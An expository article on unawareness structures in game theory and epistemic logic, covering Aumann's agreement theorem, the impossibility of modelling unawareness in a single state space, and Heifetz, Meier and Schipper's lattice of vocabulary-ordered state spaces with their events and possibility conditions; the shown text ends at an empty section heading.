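# Unawareness structures: state spaces ordered by vocabulary, and Aumann's agreement theorem for agents who are unaware of some possibilities

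## Aumann's theorem, and why a single state space has trouble with unawareness

Unawareness structures are mathematical models of agents who lack some of the concepts needed to describe their own situation. Economists and logicians use them to study people who differ in what they can think of, as well as in what they know. The usual models of knowledge contain a single list of possible situations. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, used many lists instead, each with its own vocabulary. In their model, an agent who lacks a concept reasons within a list whose vocabulary omits that concept.

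In 2013 the same three economists asked whether Robert Aumann's agreement theorem still holds when people are unaware of some possibilities. Aumann had proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same probabilities and their current opinions are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), those opinions must match. His model assumes that both people are aware of every possibility. If one of them has never thought of some possibilities, the two may be assigning probabilities to different sets of cases, and it is not obvious that the theorem still holds. Understanding the difficulty requires the standard model, Aumann's theorem, and a 1998 result that rules out the easy ways of adding unawareness to that model.

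### States, partitions and knowledge

The standard model starts from a set Ω of states. A state describes one way things might be, in enough detail to settle every relevant question, including what each person has learned. An event is a set of states. For example, the event "it rains tomorrow" is the set of all states in which it rains tomorrow. The negation of an event E, written ¬E, is the set of all states in Ω that are not in E. This definition of negation will cause trouble later.

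Each agent i has an information partition, which divides Ω into cells that do not overlap. When the true state is ω, the agent learns which cell contains ω and nothing more. That cell is her possibility set at ω, Π_i(ω), the states she cannot rule out. She knows E at ω if E holds in every state she considers possible. Collecting the states where this happens gives a new event, the event that i knows E:

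K_i(E) = {ω : Π_i(ω) ⊆ E}

Since K_i(E) is itself an event, another agent can know it or fail to know it, and K_2(K_1(E)) has an exact meaning.

An event is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, give the usual way to test for this without checking infinitely many levels. An event is self-evident if every agent knows it whenever it occurs. For partitions, this means that the event is a union of whole cells for each agent. E is common knowledge at ω exactly when some self-evident event contains ω and lies inside E. This works because tracing what one agent knows about another's knowledge means moving between overlapping cells, and a chain of such moves that starts in a self-evident event never leaves it.

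Probability enters through a prior p, a distribution over Ω that describes beliefs before anyone learns anything. It is a common prior if all agents have the same one. After learning her cell, agent i holds the posterior

p(E ∩ Π_i(ω)) / p(Π_i(ω)),

the share of the cell's probability that falls inside E. On a finite Ω where every state has positive probability, knowing an event and giving it posterior probability 1 come to the same thing.

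### Why people with a common prior cannot agree to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. He published the result "with some diffidence", because it is mathematically trivial once the framework is in place.

Take four states, 1 to 4, each with prior probability 1/4. Agent 1 has the cells {1,2} and {3,4}. Agent 2 has no information, so her only cell is Ω.

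Agent 1 gives the event {1,4} probability 1/2 in either cell, since each cell contains one of the event's two states. Agent 2 also gives it 1/2. These posteriors hold in all four states, and Ω is self-evident, so they are common knowledge, and they are equal, as Aumann's theorem requires.

The same sum proves the theorem in general. Suppose it is common knowledge at ω that agent 1's posterior for A is q_1 and agent 2's is q_2. Then some self-evident event Z contains ω, and these posteriors hold everywhere in Z. Z is a union of agent 1's cells, and each such cell C satisfies p(A ∩ C) = q_1 · p(C), so adding over the cells gives p(A ∩ Z) = q_1 · p(Z). Z is also a union of agent 2's cells, so the same addition gives p(A ∩ Z) = q_2 · p(Z). Since p(Z) is positive, q_1 = q_2.

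At state 1, agent 1 gives the event {1} probability 1/2 and agent 2 gives it 1/4. This disagreement is consistent with the theorem because it is not common knowledge. Agent 2 cannot rule out states 3 and 4, where agent 1's posterior would be 0, so she does not know what agent 1 believes. Her 1/4 is the average of the two posteriors agent 1 might have. If she learned that agent 1's posterior was 1/2, she could infer that the true state is in the cell {1,2} and would move to 1/2 herself.

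Common knowledge is a strong assumption, but the theorem needs it or something close to it. Aumann's own example shows this. It uses the same four states and the event {1,4}, but agent 2 now has the cells {1,2,3} and {4}. At state 1, agent 1's posterior is 1/2 and agent 2's is 1/3. They disagree even though each knows the other's posterior, because agent 1's is 1/2 everywhere and agent 2's is 1/3 at both states that agent 1 considers possible. However, agent 2 cannot rule out state 3, where agent 1 would be unable to tell whether agent 2's posterior was 1/3 or 1. So agent 2 does not know that agent 1 knows her posterior, and this one missing level of knowledge is enough to allow the disagreement.

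Aumann also gave a more concrete example. Two people have a uniform prior over the bias of a coin, and each privately sees one toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3; the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. If they tell each other these numbers, both can work out that one toss came up heads and the other tails, and they move to 1/2.

People who respect each other's judgement still disagree, and Aumann wondered whether this counts against the common prior. He thought the evidence was inconclusive, because people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, list the proof's assumptions as the common prior, the partitions, a positivity condition (here, p(Z) > 0) and knowledge defined from the partitions, and they credit a separate line of work with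 relaxing each one. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) adds assumptions about what the agents commonly know, including which prior they share and that each of them updates it by conditioning.

Aumann's theorem also treats the partitions themselves as common knowledge, and this is the assumption that matters for unawareness. Aumann remarked that it loses no generality, because a full description of a state already includes how each person gets her information. Each agent can therefore consider every state in Ω and every cell of everyone else's partition. This is a reasonable idealisation for an agent who only lacks information, but a strange one for an agent who lacks a concept needed to describe some of the states.

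### Lacking a concept

*Unawareness* (Schipper 2014) explains the distinction using the economist Frank Knight's contrast between risk and ambiguity. Under risk, a person can conceive of all the relevant contingencies and assign them probabilities. Under ambiguity, she can conceive of them all but has trouble assigning the probabilities. Under unawareness, she does not have some of the contingencies in mind at all. More data about the ones she does have in mind would not by itself make her aware of the others.

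Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, distinguish several kinds of unawareness: not attending to something, lacking the concepts to conceive of it, and being unable to process it. Someone who signs a contract for a new house without thinking about whether city rules allow the driveway has the concept of a city rule but isn't attending to the rules. A doctor in the 1940s had no concept of AIDS. Models that give agents poorer vocabularies fit the doctor's case most naturally, though economists also use them for cases like the driveway.

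An agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of ¬E, and has no probability for either. Unawareness is therefore different from giving E probability zero. An agent who gives E probability zero must give ¬E probability one, and so has a definite opinion about E, namely certainty that it will not happen. For example, a doctor who was certain in 1948 that no such disease as AIDS could exist would have been thinking about the disease.

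Being unaware of an event and giving it probability zero can lead to different behaviour. Schipper, in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, imagines someone buying a firm that may face a costly lawsuit. Contract 1 makes the buyer responsible for the lawsuit, and contract 2 makes the seller responsible. Contract 3 also makes the seller responsible, but the buyer pays the seller something extra if there is no lawsuit. A buyer who gives the lawsuit probability zero is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2, but prefers either to contract 3 because she expects to pay the extra sum. For her probabilities to make her indifferent among all three, both the lawsuit and its absence would need probability zero, which is impossible. A buyer who is unaware of the lawsuit is indifferent among all three because the contracts differ only in clauses about something she is not thinking about.

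The experiment works only if she reads contract 3 without starting to think about lawsuits. Schipper also considers the case where the wording of an option changes the chooser's awareness, and there one can infer very little from her choices about what she was unaware of beforehand. The logical point about E and ¬E does not depend on the experiment.

### Trying to fit unawareness into one space

Partitions rule out unawareness. Suppose an agent does not know E at ω. Her possibility set is the same at every state in her cell, so she does not know E at any of them, and therefore she knows that she does not know E. Logicians call this negative introspection. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, pairs it with a definition that the economists Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini proposed in 1994, under which an agent is aware of E if she either knows E or knows that she does not know it. Under negative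 introspection one of the two always holds, so every agent is aware of every event.

An obvious response is to keep the single space and drop the partition. John Geanakoplos suggested this in 1989, and Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, work through a version based on Sherlock Holmes. A man broke in during the night in state *a*, a strange dog did in state *b*, and nobody did in state *c*. A man would have made the household dog bark, and a strange dog would have made the cat howl. Watson notices noises but infers nothing from silence, so his possibility set is {*a*} at *a*, {*b*} at *b*, and {*a*, *b*, *c*} at *c*.

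Watson knows the event {a}, that there was a human intruder, only at a. The event that he does not know it is therefore {b,c}, and he knows that event only at b. So at c he does not know that there was a human intruder, and he does not know that he does not know. He has no knowledge about {a} at any higher level either, which looks a good deal like unawareness.

But the event that Watson is unaware of {a} is {c}. Watson never knows {c}, so "Watson does not know {c}" is true in every state. It is therefore the event Ω, which Watson always knows. So at c he knows that he does not know {c}, and by the same standard that made him unaware of a human intruder, he is aware of being unaware of a human intruder. A person can know that *something* has escaped him, but if he has in mind precisely what it is, he is no longer unaware of it.

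### The impossibility theorem

Dekel and colleagues showed that the problem extends well beyond Watson's case. They start with one state space Ω, a knowledge operator K and an unawareness operator U, where U(E) is the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E. They do not define U in terms of K or assume that K comes from possibility sets. They require only three conditions for every event E.

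- Plausibility: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). An agent who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it.
- KU introspection: K(U(E)) = ∅. She never knows, of a specific event, that she is unaware of it.
- AU introspection: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). If she is unaware of E, she is unaware of being unaware of E.

It is hard to object to any of these as a description of someone who lacks a concept. Together they give one line of algebra:

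U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω)

The first inclusion is AU introspection. The second applies plausibility to the event U(E), keeping only the part about not knowing that one does not know. The final equality holds because KU introspection makes K(U(E)) empty, so its negation is Ω. Therefore, at any state where the agent is unaware of some event, she does not know Ω.

Ω is the event that holds in every state, the counterpart of a tautology in a single state space. Most models of knowledge include necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, so the agent always knows Ω. Then ¬K(Ω) is empty, so U(E) is empty for every event E, and the agent is never unaware of anything.

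Dropping necessitation does not help much if knowledge is still monotone, meaning that whenever E ⊆ F, an agent who knows E also knows F. Every event is a subset of Ω, so an agent who knew any event would also know Ω. An agent who is unaware of something does not know Ω, so she knows no events at all. The model therefore cannot describe the doctor in the 1940s, who knew a great deal of medicine.

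Any operator defined by Π(ω) ⊆ E satisfies necessitation and monotonicity, whether or not the possibility sets Π(ω) form a partition. So the strategy of modeling unawareness by dropping partitions fails. In Watson's case, plausibility and KU introspection hold, but AU introspection fails.

One could give up both necessitation and monotonicity. Dekel and colleagues built a three-state example that does this and meets all three conditions while allowing some unawareness. In state c, the agent is unaware of {c} and of {a,b} but knows {a,c}. The drawback is that she does not know Ω at c, even though she is aware of it and {a,c} implies it.

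To rule this out, they add a fourth condition, weak necessitation, under which an agent who is aware of at least one event knows Ω. The rationale is that anyone aware of a proposition φ can at least see that φ implies φ. The condition leaves open the harder question of whether someone with no idea what φ means knows that φ implies φ. Under weak necessitation, an agent who doesn't know Ω is unaware of every event. But by the earlier line of algebra, an agent who is unaware of even one event doesn't know Ω. Such an agent is therefore unaware of all events and, by plausibility, knows none of them.

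The theorem is mathematically correct, and its proof is short enough to check easily. Its scope is more debatable. Fritz and Lederman object that the three conditions need to hold only at states that represent real situations, and that models with a single state space are then still possible.

### What a richer model has to contain

Dekel and colleagues trace the result to two assumptions built into ordinary state spaces. The first, which they call real states, is that every proposition is either true or false in every state, so a negation is a set complement. The second, event sufficiency, is that whether an agent knows or is aware of a proposition depends only on the set of states in which it is true. Together, these assumptions make all tautologies the same event. "Either the patient has a fever or she does not" and "either the patient has AIDS or she does not" are both true in every state,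 so both are Ω. The doctor in the 1940s should plainly know the first, but if she does, then in the model the doctor must also know the second.

They would rather give up real states than event sufficiency. In the standard model, a state is both the analyst's and the agent's description of how the world might be. If the agent lacks a concept, her descriptions ought to be less complete than the analyst's, and a proposition she is unaware of should be neither true nor false in the states she considers possible.

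Their appendix has a model of this kind with only two states, a real state a and a subjective state b, which is the world as the agent at a pictures it. A proposition corresponds to two sets, the states where it is true and the states where it is false, and some states may be in neither. If the proposition is true at b, the agent knows it. If it is false at b, she is aware of it but does not know it. If it is neither at b, she is unaware of it, and the claim that she knows it is false at a and has no truth value at b. Versions of all three conditions hold, and the agent is still unaware of some propositions. Dekel and colleagues offered the example only to show the limits of their impossibility result, and left open whether anyone could build a useful decision theory on it.

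Two states are enough to model one person, but Heifetz and colleagues point out that the demands grow quickly with several people. One agent may be unaware of one issue and unsure whether another agent is aware of a different one. The model then needs states that describe what the first agent thinks the second has in mind, in a vocabulary that may be poorer than the first agent's own. Heifetz and colleagues therefore use an ordered collection of separate state spaces. An agent's possibility set can lie in a poorer space than the true state, and the negation of an event no longer contains every state outside that event.

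Aumann's proof also relies on the two agents' cells covering the same event Z, because it adds up probabilities over each set of cells using the same prior p. If agent 1's possibility set lies in a space that cannot describe the lawsuit, and agent 2's lies in a space that cannot describe something else, their cells do not cover any common set of states, so the proof does not apply as it stands. The model has to count a state described in few words and its more detailed versions as cases of the same event, and it needs a prior that gives that event the same probability in every vocabulary that can express it.

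## Building the spaces: vocabularies, their ordering, projections and events

Building an ordered collection of state spaces starts with the basic facts that a description might mention. Heifetz and colleagues use three facts, p, q and r, without giving them particular meanings. For the example of the 1940s doctor, we can let p be "the patient has a fever", q "the patient has lost weight" and r "the patient has AIDS". The doctor can think about p and q but not about r.

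1. List the basic facts: p, q and r.
2. Form one space for every subset of the list, including the empty subset. Each subset is a vocabulary, and a state in its space settles every fact in that vocabulary and leaves out the rest. The vocabulary {p, q} gives the space S_pq, with the four states (p, q), (p, ¬q), (¬p, q) and (¬p, ¬q). The empty vocabulary gives S_∅, whose only state is a blank description.
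3. Order the spaces. S' ⪰ S, or "S' is at least as expressive as S", when the vocabulary of S' includes the vocabulary of S. Some pairs have no order. S_pq lacks r and S_qr lacks p, so neither is at least as expressive as the other.
4. Define a projection from each space onto every poorer one by erasing the facts that the poorer vocabulary lacks. The image of (p, ¬q, r) in S_pq is (p, ¬q). The projection must be surjective, meaning that every state in the poorer space is the image of at least one richer state.
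5. Check that the projections commute. Going from S_pqr straight to S_p must lead to the same state as going there by way of S_pq or S_pr.

Three facts give eight spaces. One has a single state, three have two states each, three have four each and one has eight, so Ω has 27 states. The total is 3 × 3 × 3 because each fact can be true, false or absent. With n facts there are 2^n spaces and 3^n states. These states describe only the patient. A full model also has to describe what each agent knows and is aware of, which adds states but does not change the five steps.

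Projections that only erase facts always commute, because erasing q and then r has the same result as erasing r and then q. A modeler who draws the states and arrows by hand has to check that her projections commute. Suppose she sends (p, q, r) to (p, q) and then to (p), but sends (p, r) to (¬p) by mistake. The patient then has a fever if she drops r first and no fever if she drops q first.

With a single agent, some of these projections would be unnecessary. Heifetz and colleagues describe Modica and Rustichini's 1999 model as having projections only from the full description to each poorer space. With several agents, someone whose possibilities lie in S_pq may think about a colleague who has only the concept of a fever. The model then needs a projection from S_pq to S_p, and projecting from the full description to S_pq and then to S_p must give the same result as projecting directly to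 S_p.

A space also doesn't have to contain every combination of facts. Rathke (2025), in *A representation theorem for events within lattice structures of state-spaces*, uses an example with two poor spaces, {a, ¬a} and {b, ¬b}, and a richer space {c_1, c_2, c_3} above them. The states c_1 and c_2 project to a, and c_3 projects to ¬a. In the other poor space, c_1 projects to b, and c_2 and c_3 project to ¬b. No state combines b with ¬a, so b implies a, but only someone with both concepts can see or state this connection.

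The formal definition requires disjoint sets, an order on them and projections between them, with no reference to facts. Heifetz and colleagues describe "vocabulary" as the intended interpretation. Constructing the states from a formal language is a separate task.

### Why the spaces are disjoint and form a lattice

The state (p) in S_p differs from the set {(p, q), (p, ¬q)} in S_pq. A doctor who considers both (p, q) and (p, ¬q) possible knows about the fever and is unsure about the weight loss. A doctor who considers only (p) possible knows about the fever and does not have weight loss in mind. The model can distinguish the two doctors because each state belongs to exactly one space, so we can tell an agent's vocabulary from any state she considers possible.

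In a lattice, any two spaces have a join and a meet. The join is the poorest space that is at least as expressive as both, so the join of S_p and S_q is S_pq. The meet is the richest space that is at most as expressive as both, so the meet of S_pq and S_qr is S_q. Heifetz and colleagues require a complete lattice, in which every set of spaces has a join and a meet. Any finite lattice is complete.

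The model needs joins for compound statements. Suppose s is a fourth fact, and a modeler includes S_pqr and S_pqs but leaves out S_pq. Both spaces can express "p and q", and neither is poorer than the other. The statement then has no single poorest space, so it is unclear which concepts a person needs to think about it. If the modeler includes S_pq, it is the poorest space that can express the statement.

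A collection of spaces can form a lattice and still describe people poorly. For example, the four spaces S_∅, S_p, S_q and S_pqr form a lattice in which the join of S_p and S_q is S_pqr. In that model, nobody can think "fever and weight loss" without also having the concept of AIDS.

### Events, negation, "and" and "or"

In a single state space, any set of states is an event. Here the definition is stricter. Take a space S and a set B of states in S, called the base. The event B↑ consists of B and all its extensions, the richer states that project into B:

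B↑ = {ω : ω lies in some S' ⪰ S, and ω_S ∈ B}

The base space of an event E, written S(E), is the least expressive space in which E can be expressed.

The base of the event "r is true" is the single state (r) in S_r. The extensions add two states in S_pr, two in S_qr and four in S_pqr, so the event has nine states.

The negation takes the complement inside the base space and then extends it:

¬(B↑) = (S \ B)↑

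"r is false" is therefore the extension of (¬r), and it also has nine states. The other nine states of Ω, those in S_∅, S_p, S_q and S_pq, belong to neither "r is true" nor "r is false" because their vocabularies do not contain r. The 1940s doctor's possibilities are all among these nine.

The conjunction of several events is their intersection, and its base space is the join of their base spaces. "p and q" has the base (p, q) in S_pq, and its three states are (p, q), (p, q, r) and (p, q, ¬r). De Morgan's law defines disjunction from negation and conjunction, so "p or q" means "not (not p and not q)". Its base is the three states of S_pq in which at least one of the two facts is true. Each of them has two extensions in S_pqr, so the event contains nine states.

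| Event | Base space | States |
|---|---|---|
| r is true | S_r | 9 |
| r is false | S_r | 9 |
| p and q | S_pq | 3 |
| p or q | S_pq | 9 |
| p or not p | S_p | 18 |
| r or not r | S_r | 18 |
| r and not r | S_r | 0 |

"p or not p" and "r or not r" each contain 18 states, but not the same 18. The doctor can therefore know the statement about the fever while being unaware of the one about AIDS. In a single state space this was impossible, because both statements are the same event, Ω.

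### Four easy mistakes

These operations look enough like ordinary set operations that it is easy to slip back into the ordinary ones.

The set complement of "r is true" has 18 states, and only nine of them belong to "r is false". If a modeler used the complement as the negation, every state in S_pq, including (p, q), would count as a state in which the patient does not have AIDS. The 1940s doctor would then know that the patient does not have AIDS, when he should have no opinion on the matter. Heifetz and colleagues mention a similar result in a 2001 model by Christian Ewerhart, which keeps a standard information structure. In that model, anyone who is unaware of an event believes its negation.

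Very few subsets of Ω are events. The set containing only (p) is not one, because it leaves out the extensions of (p), such as (p, q). In the three-fact example, Ω has 134,217,728 subsets, and only 310 of the nonempty ones are events. A practical example of a set that is not an event comes from Schipper's lawsuit example. Under contract 1, the buyer gets 80 if there is a lawsuit and 100 if there is none. She also gets 100 in the single state of the poorer space, which doesn't mention lawsuits. The set of states where she gets 100 includes that poorer state but not all of its extensions, so it is not an event. Schipper still lets people choose among such contracts, because a theory of choice under unawareness should be able to cover them.

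Using the union for "or" gives too many states. The union of "p is true" and "q is true" has 15 states, while "p or q" has nine. In the six extra states, such as (p), one fact is true and the other is absent. The union also isn't an event. It contains both (p) and (q), so it would have to be based in a space below both S_p and S_q. The only such space is S_∅, and the only nonempty event based there is the whole of Ω.

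This means that "p is true" is not a subset of "p or q", even though in ordinary logic p implies "p or q" for any q. Here, a doctor who knows that the patient has a fever does not thereby know that the patient has a fever or AIDS, because thinking about the disjunction requires both concepts. This makes sense for an agent's knowledge, though it is unfamiliar as a statement about sets.

The fourth trap is that contraposition can fail. The event "p and q" is a subset of "p is true", but "p is false" is not a subset of "not (p and q)". The state (¬p) belongs to "p is false" but not to "not (p and q)", which contains only states whose vocabulary includes q. For nonempty events, contraposition is safe only if both events have the same base space.

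### Why each space has its own empty event

No state belongs to "r and not r" or to "p and not p". If both events were simply the empty set, negation would not be well defined, because the empty set would need two different negations. One should be "r or not r", which has 18 states, and the other should be "p or not p", which is a different set of 18 states. The empty set would also have no definite base space, although someone surely needs the concept of AIDS to think "she has AIDS and she does not".

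Heifetz and colleagues therefore give each space S its own empty event, ∅_S, a contradiction phrased in the vocabulary of S. They define S↑ and ∅_S as negations of each other.

Schipper compares events by both their states and their base spaces. E ⊆ F requires that every state in E also be in F and that the base space of E be at least as expressive as the base space of F. A contradiction therefore implies only what its own vocabulary can express. For example, "p and not p" does not imply r, because its base space, S_p, cannot express r.

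Rathke objects that having several empty events violates the axioms of set theory. Under the axiom of extensionality, two sets with the same members are the same set, so there is only one empty set. The objection is fair to the 2004 text, which defines an event as a subset of Ω and then adds the extra empty events separately. Schipper's 2012 paper already avoids the problem by defining an event as a pair (E, S) of a set of states and a base space. The pairs (∅, S_p) and (∅, S_r) are different because their base spaces differ, even though both contain the same empty set. A nonempty event determines its own base space, so in practice people write only the set. Rathke also writes events as pairs, so his objection applies to little more than the notation.

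His alternative has worse problems. He keeps a single empty set and makes the lowest space in the lattice empty, whereas Heifetz and colleagues give it one state. Under his definitions, the negation of any tautology S↑ is the pair (Ω, ∅), an event that holds in every state. So the negation of "r or not r" is true everywhere, and negating it again returns the same event. This negation also requires no concepts, whereas the original statement requires r. Finally, the other spaces cannot project onto his lowest space, because no function maps a nonempty set into the empty set.

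Most of Rathke's paper is about a shorter way of listing events. In his example, the event {c_1} in the rich space and the event b in {b, ¬b} pick out the same rich state. When events pick out the same rich states, he keeps only the one from the poorest space, which reduces 15 events to eight, one for each subset of the rich space. He argues that the full list can be recovered whenever richer spaces have more states than poorer ones. An analyst of unawareness would need to recover it, because {c_1} and b require different concepts and the short list keeps only b.

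Schipper notes that the events do not form an algebra in the usual sense, because there are several empty events. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) keeps the idea of incomplete descriptions, but its events form a Boolean algebra, the familiar structure that ordinary sets have under "and", "or" and "not". It gives awareness its own correspondence, a rule assigned to the states, instead of defining awareness in terms of knowledge. But a Boolean algebra has only one event that is always true, so "p or not p" and "r or not r" are again the same event, and an awareness operator on events cannot treat them differently.

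### What a richer vocabulary can add

A projection maps every state in the richer space to a state in the poorer one. It is also surjective, so every poorer state has at least one richer version. A richer vocabulary can therefore split a state into several. Schipper connects this with the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 remark that a state of a smaller world corresponds to a set of states in a larger one.

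The framework cannot represent two other kinds of discovery. In one, a richer vocabulary adds a situation that had no description at all in the poorer one. In the other, the richer vocabulary reveals that a situation the agent had in mind was impossible all along, which would leave a poorer state with no richer version.

Philosophers call splitting old possibilities "refinement" and adding new ones "expansion". Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine someone deciding whether to see a film. She knows it will be in French or German, and a thriller or a comedy, which gives four possibilities. If she realises that the language might be easy or difficult, refinement splits each possibility in two, giving eight. If she instead realises that the film could be a drama, expansion keeps the original four and adds a French drama and a German drama.

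The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, arrive at a similar distinction by defining a state as a list of what each available act would lead to. Two acts, each with two possible consequences, give four states.

- Discovering a third act gives eight states. Each old state splits in two, depending on what the new act would lead to, and erasing the new act projects the eight states back onto the four.
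- Discovering a third consequence gives nine states. Four of them are the old ones, and the other five involve the new consequence and have no counterpart among the old states.

Karni and Vierø remark in a footnote that one could build a lattice like Schipper's by forming a space for every set of acts and every set of consequences. These spaces are ordered, but the construction doesn't provide projections between spaces that differ in their consequences. The smaller space is contained in the larger one, so the two are not even disjoint, and the five new states have no natural image. One could force a projection by relabeling the new consequence as an old one, but the less aware agent would then be mistaking one outcome for another, which is different from being unaware.

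In Dietrich's *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (2018), an agent's states group together some of the objective states and may leave others out. He describes a planner choosing a site on an island for a nuclear power plant. If the planner thinks of a tsunami but not of the direction it might come from, his states are too coarse. If he has not thought of a tsunami at all, they are not exhaustive. Unawareness structures can represent the first case directly. In the second, every tsunami state must have an image in the planner's space, so the modeler has to describe that state in terms the planner has, perhaps as a day with fine weather.

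In the film example, erasing "drama" from the description of a French drama leaves a French film that is neither a thriller nor a comedy. If the viewer's space includes that state, adding "drama" to the vocabulary splits it. If she took thrillers and comedies to be the only genres, her space has no such state, so the French drama has no projection there. The three-fact example avoids this problem because it contains every combination of true and false, including the one where all the facts are false.

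So a "none of the above" state can turn an expansion into a refinement. De Canson (2024) argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that all growth in awareness works this way. In her example, someone with a wrapped book thinks it might be a novel or a book of poems, and has never heard of short stories. On the standard interpretation of probability, the agent's possibilities must cover everything that could be the case, so they already included "something else", and learning about short stories splits that possibility.

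The usual objection is that we have no basis for choosing a probability for "something else", because we know nothing about the prospects we are unaware of. De Canson quotes the philosopher Richard Bradley, who raised it in 2017, and replies that choosing this probability is sometimes easier than choosing probabilities for ordinary propositions. If the friend who gave the book talks mostly about experimental literature, it may be quite clear that the book is probably neither a novel nor poetry, but much less clear how likely it is to be a novel.

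Her reply deals with the objection about probabilities, but a modeler still has to ask whether the agent has "something else" in mind. A person who suspects she has overlooked a genre is in a different position from one who has never doubted her list, and putting the same extra state in both their spaces makes it harder to tell them apart.

Even pure refinement doesn't settle how beliefs should change. Karni and Vierø's axioms imply that the relative probabilities of the old states stay the same after each one splits. In Steele and Stefánsson's counterexample, the filmgoer thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so once it occurs to her that a film's language can be easy or difficult, she expects easy language. She associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely, relative to a comedy, than it did before. One could object that she should have expected a thriller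 from the start, but Steele and Stefánsson answer that she lacked one link in the inference, the idea that language can vary in difficulty. The example seems convincing as a description of how people revise their beliefs, and the projections are consistent with it, because they determine only which old state each new state belongs to. The probabilities require a separate assumption.

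## Placing agents in the lattice and checking what they know and are aware of

Each agent i is represented by a possibility correspondence Π_i, a rule that gives every state ω in Ω a nonempty possibility set Π_i(ω). It replaces the partition in Aumann's model, except that the possibility set may lie in a poorer space than the one containing ω. For example, if the true state is (p, ¬q, r) and the 1940s doctor has taken the patient's temperature but hasn't weighed her, his possibility set is {(p, q), (p, ¬q)} in S_pq.

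### Six conditions on possibility sets

Heifetz and colleagues impose six conditions on the rule. Two spaces, S_p with the states (p) and (¬p) and S_pr with four states, are nearly enough to show what the conditions forbid. Suppose a doctor always knows whether the patient has a fever and never thinks about AIDS. Her possibility set is {(p)} at the three states with a fever and {(¬p)} at the three without. This assignment meets all six conditions.

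Confinedness requires Π_i(ω) to lie in a single space, no richer than the space of ω. If the doctor's possibility set at (p, r) were {(p), (p, r)}, she would both have and lack the concept of AIDS. Her possibility set at (p) also cannot be {(p, r), (p, ¬r)}, because the state (p) describes a situation as someone without the concept of AIDS would, and no one in that situation can be thinking about AIDS.

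Ordinary reflexivity means that an agent never rules out the true state. Here the true state may be described in words she lacks, so generalized reflexivity requires only that ω ∈ Π_i(ω)↑, meaning that the true state's projection into her space is among the states she considers possible. This prevents her from being certain of something false. The condition fails if the doctor's possibility set is {(¬p)} at all six states, because she is then certain that a feverish patient has no fever.

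Under stationarity, if ω' is in Π_i(ω), then Π_i(ω') = Π_i(ω). An agent can't consider a state possible if she would have different information there. This condition fails for a doctor whose possibility set is {(p), (¬p)} when there is a fever and {(¬p)} when there is none. She can't rule out (¬p) when there is a fever, although she would know (¬p) if it were true. She could notice that she doesn't know it and infer the fever, much as Watson could have learned from silence.

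The other three conditions compare Π_i(ω) with the possibility set at a projection ω_S. Since ω_S describes the same person in the same situation as ω, but with a smaller vocabulary, the two possibility sets must be consistent.

Projections preserve awareness if, whenever ω is in its own possibility set, its projection ω_S is in its own too. An agent with the whole vocabulary of the fuller description must therefore have the whole vocabulary of the shorter one. The condition fails if the doctor's possibility set is {ω} at each state ω of S_pr and {(¬p)} at both states of S_p, because (p, r) is then in its own possibility set and (p) is not. This example also breaks generalized reflexivity. With only two spaces, any failure of the condition must also break either generalized reflexivity or confinedness, because there is no space below S_p that could contain the agent's possibility set. If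 S_∅ is added, the condition can fail while those two hold, as when the doctor is fully aware at (p, r) but considers only the blank state possible at (p).

Projections preserve ignorance if Π_i(ω)↑ ⊆ Π_i(ω_S)↑. This means the agent must not gain knowledge or concepts when words are removed from the description of a state. The condition fails if, for example, she considers all four states possible at every state in S_pr, but only (p) at (p) and only (¬p) at (¬p). She would then learn whether the patient has a fever when AIDS is dropped from the description.

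Finally, projections preserve knowledge if an agent moved to a less expressive space keeps all the knowledge that space can express. When Π_i(ω) lies in a space at least as expressive as S, the set Π_i(ω_S) must be the image of Π_i(ω) in S. This fails if the doctor's possibility set is {ω} at each state of S_pr and {(p), (¬p)} at both states of S_p, because she then knows about the fever at (p, r) but is uncertain about it at (p). The economist Spyros Galanis has studied a variant without this condition.

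The list has some redundancy. If ω is in its own possibility set, preservation of knowledge puts ω_S in the possibility set at ω_S, so preservation of awareness follows, which is why Schipper leaves it off his list. In a lattice of two spaces, preservation of knowledge also implies preservation of ignorance, and the example where ignorance is not preserved violates both conditions.

With three spaces, the preservation of ignorance does not follow from the other five conditions. Suppose the doctor considers only the blank state possible at every state in S_pr and at the blank state itself, only (p) possible at (p), and only (¬p) possible at (¬p). She is then unaware of fevers when the description includes AIDS, but becomes aware of them when someone deletes AIDS from it. This violates only the preservation of ignorance.

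### One rule for every projection

Belardinelli and Schipper (2024) prove in *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* that removing vocabulary the agent is unaware of from the description of a state leaves her possibility set unchanged. That is, Π_i(ω_S) = Π_i(ω) whenever S is at least as expressive as the space containing Π_i(ω).

The conditions also settle the remaining cases. Let L be the space containing Π_i(ω), and let M be the meet of L and S. Then

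Π_i(ω_S) = the image of Π_i(ω) in M.

The proof begins with the preservation of knowledge, which makes Π_i(ω_M) the image of Π_i(ω) in M. The preservation of ignorance, applied from ω to ω_S and then from ω_S to ω_M, puts Π_i(ω_S) in a space no richer than L and no poorer than M. Confinedness makes that space no richer than S, so it must be M. Π_i(ω_S) then contains ω_M by generalized reflexivity, so it equals Π_i(ω_M) by stationarity. Conversely, the rule implies all three projection conditions.

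Every state in a poorer space is the image of some state in the top space, so a modeler only has to choose possibility sets for the top space and can derive the rest. If two top states share an image but imply different possibility sets for it, no assignment for the poorer space satisfies the conditions.

### Why one fact needs six states

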